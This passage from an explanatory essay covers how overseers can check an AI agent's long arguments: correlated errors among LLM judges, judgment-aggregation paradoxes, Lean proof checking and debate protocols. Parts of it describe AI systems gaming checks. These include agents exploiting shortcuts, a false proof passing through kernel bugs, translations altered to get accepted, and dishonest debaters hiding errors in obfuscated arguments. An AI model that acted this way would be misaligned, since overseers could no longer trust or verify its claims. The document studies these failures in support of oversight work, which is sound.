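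That formula treats the two answers as equally likely before the vote, but each of the agent's 200 claims is 99% likely to be true. A claim that two of the three checkers reject is therefore still about 92% likely to be true. On average, the majority would reject 1.9 of the two false claims and 5.5 of the 198 true ones, so the overseer should check the rejected claims before discarding them.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

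Voting helps much less if the checkers tend to be wrong about the same claims. The table shows three checkers who are each right 90% of the time. Some claims always fool all three, and the checkers' other errors are independent.

| Share of claims that always fool all three | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| 6% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
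| 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In the third row, a unanimous verdict is slightly less reliable than the average verdict, because a split vote shows that the checkers aren't all wrong about the claim.

Different language models make many of the same errors, as do repeated runs of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

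Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the majority was right less often than the average judge (68% compared with 71%).

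Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

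A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate majority. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strongest judges together, without the others, did better than all eleven. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

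A checker may also share errors with the system it checks. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have given that answer too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. An overseer therefore can't work out a panel's reliability from its members' separate scores. They need to test the panel on some of the system's past claims, including known errors, and count how many false claims it approves.

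### How many objections should stop a claim

A simple majority is only one possible rule for combining verdicts. *Theoria* (2026) tried different rules for combining three AI methods of checking answers to 185 difficult exam questions. The rules differed in how many answers they approved and how many of those were right.

| Approvals required | Share of answers approved | Share of approved answers that were right |
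|---|---|---|
| All three | 36% | 97.0% |
| At least two | 59% | 93.6% |
| At least one | 76% | 89.3% |

Only unanimous approval exceeds the 0.95 threshold for the termination letter, and its figure comes from just 67 answers, two of them wrong. The best rule depends on how harmful it is to accept a false claim and to reject a true one. It also depends on how the checkers' errors are related, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows using the votes of 28 models.

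A majority rule can miss many mistakes. In Wang, Singh and colleagues' *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models marked the faulty steps in solutions to mathematics problems. When a majority had to mark the same step, 86–93% of the steps the panels marked were faulty, but the panels found only 38–63% of the faulty steps. Treating a step as faulty if any model marked it worked much better overall. Even three runs of one model, followed by a discussion among them, did much better than a single run, mainly because they found more of the errors.

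*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) shows how a majority vote can override a correct objection. Three AI judges assessed claims for which the evidence was mixed. In 14 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, all three judges made the mistake. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that didn't take a side. An overseer who acted on a single objection could have caught those 13 errors, but not the 14 where no judge objected.

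### Majorities that contradict themselves

Voting creates a further problem when claims are logically connected, even if every checker reasons perfectly. Suppose the agent gives this short argument:

- A: The agreement lets the company leave without penalty if it gives ninety days' notice.
- B: The company's email of 1 March was valid notice.
- Conclusion: The company can leave without penalty on 30 May.

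Suppose also that the conclusion is true only if both premises are. Three checkers review the argument.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Checker 2 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Checker 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Each checker is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects their conjunction. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. With three premises, everyone can reject the conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an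 example in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. The premises are that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three employees accept each premise, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the conjunction of those claims and its denial. No voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

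- It works for every combination of votes, provided that each person's own judgements are rational in the sense of the last condition.
- It treats all voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- It treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same support get the same verdict, and the verdict on a claim depends only on the votes about that claim.
- The group's judgements are rational. The group accepts every claim or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

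The table contains a short proof for three checkers. Two of the checkers accept A, two accept B, and two accept that A and B are not both true. If the rule treats all checkers alike and all claims alike, the group must accept all three claims or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, it must accept that A is false, that B is false and that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

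### Votes and credences

*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) shows that the dilemma exactly matches the lottery paradox in one respect. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, one winner, and equal odds for each ticket. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose is true in two of the three possible outcomes, but no outcome makes all three claims true. If we replace the outcomes with voters, we get the votes of the three employees. Two thirds of them accept each premise, but nobody accepts all three. The share of votes for a claim behaves mathematically like a credence, so accepting claims by majority is like accepting them by a probability threshold.

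Dietrich and List use this parallel to prove a similar theorem about belief. Except in some limiting cases, no rule for turning credences into all-or-nothing beliefs can meet four conditions together: it works for any coherent credences, it produces beliefs that are consistent and settle every question, it makes belief in a claim depend only on the credence in that claim, and it leaves certainties unchanged. If the beliefs need not settle every question but must include everything that follows from them, the only rule left is to believe a claim only when it is certain. The result follows from a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable demands.

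Dietrich and List think the best responses are to let belief in one claim depend on the credences in others, as Levi's and Leitgeb's rules do, or to weaken the demand for closure, as Kyburg did. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn used research on the lottery paradox to prove a variant of List and Pettit's theorem.

The parallel also explains how large a majority is needed to rule out contradictions. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, will never contradict itself if it accepts only claims with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For A, B and their conjunction, this means more than two thirds, so all three checkers must agree. For the agent's 40 premises and its main conclusion, it means more than 40/41, so a single objection would block a claim on any panel of up to 41 checkers. The claims the overseer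 accepts will be consistent, but there may be few of them.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

An overseer who needs a decision on every argument can have the checkers vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. In the example, the overseer would accept A, B and the conclusion. The overseer gets reasons for the conclusion and can see which premises are disputed, but overrules two checkers who think the conclusion is false.

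Alternatively, the checkers can vote only on the conclusion, which they reject 2–1. This respects their overall opinions, but the overseer doesn't learn why they rejected it. Here, the two who rejected it each think the other's objection is mistaken.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) compares how often the two methods reach the right answer. If all the premises are true, voting on the premises is at least as accurate as voting on the conclusion. If any premise is false, voting on the conclusion is at least as accurate, because it accepts the conclusion only when a single majority accepts every premise, while voting on the premises can wrongly accept it when different majorities approve different premises. The table gives the chance of the right verdict when three checkers' errors are independent.

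| Argument | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two premises, both true; checkers 90% accurate on each | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Two premises, one false; checkers 90% accurate on each | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 40 premises, all true; checkers 98% accurate on each | 95.4% | 41.9% |
| 40 premises, one false; checkers 98% accurate on each | 99.89% | 99.98% |

For a long argument, voting on the conclusion rejects too many sound arguments. Each checker has only about a 45% chance of approving all 40 true steps, so adding checkers would make the majority even more likely to reject the argument. List finds the same effect with two premises when each checker's accuracy on a premise is below √0.5, or about 71%.

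A correct verdict can also rest on a mistake, as when a group rightly rejects a conclusion because it rejected the wrong premise. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, conclude that voting on the premises is clearly better for an overseer who wants the right answer for the right reasons. If the overseer only wants the right answer, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

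These figures are too optimistic if the checkers miss the same false steps. Suppose 30% of false steps get past all three checkers, and an unsound version of the agent's argument has one false step. If the checkers approve all 40 steps, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 67% to about 87%, still below the 95% needed for the termination letter.

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer questions three times each, then gave more weight to answers whose supporting steps appeared in many of the 12 solutions. This weighting was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the final answers, and used about four times as much computation. The weighting helped more when the vote was tied. In a small study, readers took a median of 3.4 minutes per question, instead of 5.1, to find the main step behind an answer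 or the point where two answers diverged. The models were solving problems rather than checking someone else's argument, so the experiment is only an indirect test of voting on premises.

*DiscernBench* (2026), which tests groups of AI agents on institutional decisions, recommends checking how intermediate judgements carry over into the final decision, as well as whether that decision is correct.

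### Fixing an order of priority

List and Pettit describe voting on the premises as one case of a broader strategy of deciding some claims first and letting them determine the others. An overseer can extend this by putting all the claims in order and having the checkers vote on each in turn, unless earlier decisions already settle it. With the votes in the example, the result depends on the order.

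| Order | A | B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, conclusion | Accept | Accept | Accept, because A and B settle it |
| A, conclusion, B | Accept | Reject, because the earlier votes settle it | Reject |
| B, conclusion, A | Reject, because the earlier votes settle it | Accept | Reject |

This method always gives a consistent answer, and it lets the overseer start with the claims the checkers judge best. But whoever sets the order can decide the outcome. If the checkers follow the order of the agent's report, the agent sets it. The overseer should therefore choose the order before seeing any votes.

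The checkers could also resolve their disagreement by discussing it. Discussion helped the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment find faulty steps, but in *SLMJury* (2026), no group of debating models judged answers more accurately than its strongest member did alone.

When the votes conflict, the overseer may do better to get one more check than to choose between voting rules. Suppose a lawyer examines whether the email of 1 March was valid notice. If it wasn't, the argument fails and nobody needs to examine A. If it was, Checker 2 has no objection left, and a majority now accepts A, B and the conclusion. The vote for A is still only 2–1, so the lawyer should read that clause too before the company sends the letter.

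## Proof checkers, and arguments too long for anyone to check

Every member of a panel of checkers may overlook the same false step. In mathematics, an overseer can instead have a program check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes formal proofs, which computers check exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To produce one in Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in a programming language. Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

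The overseer therefore doesn't need to know how reliable the proof's author is, which matters more now that AI systems write many formal proofs. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

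Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 1 in 22,000. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, the overseer no longer has to rely on each step separately. The result can then be wrong only if the formal statement doesn't match what people meant, the axioms are inconsistent or the checker is faulty. If the chances of these were 1%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the total chance of error would be at most 1.2% by the sum rule, and it would be about the same for a proof with ten million steps.

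### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0.

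People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally writes a definition that nothing satisfies, any claim about everything that satisfies it is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

The formal statement may also express a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

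Checking the statement can take a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard mathematical library. Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without such a machine have to trust someone else's report that Lean accepted the proof.

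Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises readers to choose precautions based on whether a proof comes from themselves, someone they trust, or someone who may be trying to trick them. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, warns that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. He describes a program called Comparator that checks proofs against a challenge file, which contains the theorem but leaves the proof blank. If an overseer writes or reviews the challenge file, an agent can't succeed by changing the theorem.

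The kernel can also be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

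In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs to get through, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in nanoda. A second checker makes an accidental error much less likely to get through, but an AI system searching for any proof that passes may find one that exploits bugs in both checkers.

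Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still cause a mistake, so the developers also produced a version of the kernel in another programming language. As of October 2026, rechecking with external kernels did not yet scale to the largest formal proofs.

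### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. By the classification theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, although some put the total closer to 10,000, according to Scientific American.

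In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious.

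The most substantial gap was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a 1986 proof by Walter relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their formal proof reaches the theorem by a different route.

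A user of the classification still has to trust its definitions. Xena reports that the definitions behind the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and that the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. If a definition had failed to describe one of the sporadic groups, that group would probably have been missing from the list, and the statement would have been false. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a longer list would make the theorem easier to prove.

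The old proof is a real case of the preface paradox. It had 34 serious problems in 15,000 pages, or about one every 440 pages. The articles averaged about 30 pages, so if the problems were scattered at random, about 93% of the articles would contain none. A reader with a threshold of 0.9 could therefore accept each article while being almost certain that the whole proof contained a serious problem. Formalisation located the problems and let mathematicians repair them. Someone who accepts the definitions, the axioms and the checker can now accept all the steps of the formal proof together, without having to add that some step is probably wrong.

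Mathematicians had accepted the theorem long before. They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which they closed in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the classification to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Those who relied on the theorem after 2004 relied on an argument that was unsound as published. Whether they were right to do so depends on how likely the theorem was to be true despite such errors, which was q for the supply agreement. They had good reasons to think it was likely, because specialists can often repair a faulty proof without changing the theorem, and nobody had found a simple group missing from the list.

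The three accounts of acceptability treat this history differently. The threshold rule lets a mathematician accept the theorem and also accept that its proof contains mistakes. On Smith's account, a mistake in a carefully refereed article would need explaining, so a mathematician with no specific evidence of a mistake could have accepted that each article was correct and, by conjunction closure, that all 15,000 pages were correct.

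The knowledge-based account needs refining, because a mathematical theorem is true in every possible situation and so could not easily have been false. Defenders of the safety condition usually ask whether the same way of reasoning could easily have led to a different, false belief. Walter's proof relied on a false claim about groups, and reasoning from that claim could have led to such a belief. This is a reason to deny that the proof put its readers in a position to know the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

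A formal proof doesn't show that the written argument it was translated from is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. The formal proof still establishes its theorem, so an overseer who needs only the theorem can rely on it, but one who wants to reuse a method from the written argument has to check that argument separately.

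An overseer could use a proof checker on part of the agent's argument about the supply agreement. Suppose 30 of its 40 steps are deductions and the other ten report what is in the documents. If Lean checks the deductions, only the ten reports remain to be checked, and the chance that they are all true is about 90%. Confirming five of them by hand would raise this to just over 95%, provided the formal version is faithful. If the deadline is in business days but the formal version uses calendar days, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong deadline.

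### An error that nobody can find

Many arguments rest on judgements about evidence that nobody knows how to formalise. One proposal for checking them is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters break the dispute into smaller claims, focus on one of them, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can decide. The judge may then need to examine only a small part of a very long argument, if an honest debater can steer the debate towards an opponent's mistake.

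*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often avoid refutation by using an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano thought people could construct such arguments for all the physics questions the two had been studying.

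In a simplified example, two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no such factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of objection to the honest argument, saying that the proof of the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

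The judge can't easily tell the two arguments apart by checking steps at random. Suppose a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain a certain number of false steps. The table shows how many steps the judge must check and find true to be at least 95% sure that the argument is sound.

| False steps if the argument is unsound | Steps the judge must check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 948 |
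| 10 | 254 |
| 100 | 28 |

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. The honest arguments in their examples were also long, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

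Obfuscated arguments make the preface paradox a practical problem. An unlocated error in a book does little harm to a reader who uses one claim at a time, but the conclusion of a long argument can depend on every step. A judge who rejects conjunction closure can accept each step of an obfuscated argument without accepting its false conclusion. But that judge would be equally suspicious of an honest argument of the same length, and would lose the benefit of debate.

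An honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that any mistake in their argument would have been easy to find. A mathematician might do this for the proof of the test in the RSA example, since checking it is much easier than factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that debaters could always do this, because an expert's confidence may come from long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson can follow.

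### Letting a debater be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
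2. The prover divides the question into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, and wins points if the new probabilities show an error in that direction. The estimator loses the same number.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it until they reach a claim that a human can judge. Later rounds carry larger rewards.

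Suppose the prover's argument has 40 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 97.5% probability of being true and give zero probability to all 40 being true. The prover can gain very little by challenging any one of the 40 estimates, because a true step is only 2.5 percentage points more probable than the estimator said. The estimator is in a similar position to Makinson's writer, and the rules no longer penalise it for failing to identify the false step.

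Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of dividing the question can secure a certain minimum average score against any estimator. Second, for any prover, some estimator that needs only modestly more computation limits the prover's average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Developers could therefore use the prover's average score to tell whether training had produced a system that answers correctly.

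Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the answer. If each subclaim's verdict changes with probability at most ε, the answer must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim in dispute is that most do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are reversed, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 40 of its steps, the sum rule gives a ρ of 40.

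The protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals that number, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving over checking the whole argument. The second result doesn't require stability, so the estimator can still defeat unstable arguments that are wrong, but it will also defeat correct ones because the protocol can't distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims.

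An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the current version lists them as authors.

The theorem doesn't show how often honest arguments about real questions are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which other forms of debate showed some signs of helping judges reach accurate verdicts. But Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments were long and depended on many steps, so the new protocol might reject them unless a prover could find more stable versions. The agent's 40-step argument about the supply agreement would have the same difficulty. A prover would do better to look for several separate pieces of evidence that the company can leave the agreement, each sufficient on its own.

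### A limit on systems that never make a false claim

An overseer might hope to avoid all this with a system that makes no false claims and abstains when it is unsure. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system has a limit, using strict definitions of three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain.
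- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. A simple case shows why. Suppose a system always gives some response when asked whether a program will eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that gets the system's response about G itself, then runs forever if the response is that G will stop, and stops at once if it is anything else.

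An accurate system can't answer that G will stop, because giving that answer would make it false. So it gives some other response, and G stops. People who trust the system can follow this short proof and know that G stops, but the system can never give that answer. Developers could extend the system to handle G, but someone could then write a similar program about the extended system.

The theorem guarantees only that some problems of this kind exist. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also prove a version for calibrated systems, in which a system abstains on a program that provably has at least a 99% chance of stopping. But they count a system as calibrated only if its stated probability is within 0.25 of the true one for every program on which it gives a verdict, whereas ordinary calibration concerns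 averages over many claims.

Trust in this sense means accepting in advance that everything the system will ever claim is true, which covers far more claims than a 200-claim report. The human proof about G depends on that assumption. An overseer who accepts a system's claims one at a time, while expecting some to be false, doesn't make that assumption and so can't use the proof. The agent that investigated the supply agreement isn't accurate in this sense, since about 1% of its claims are false, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can do.
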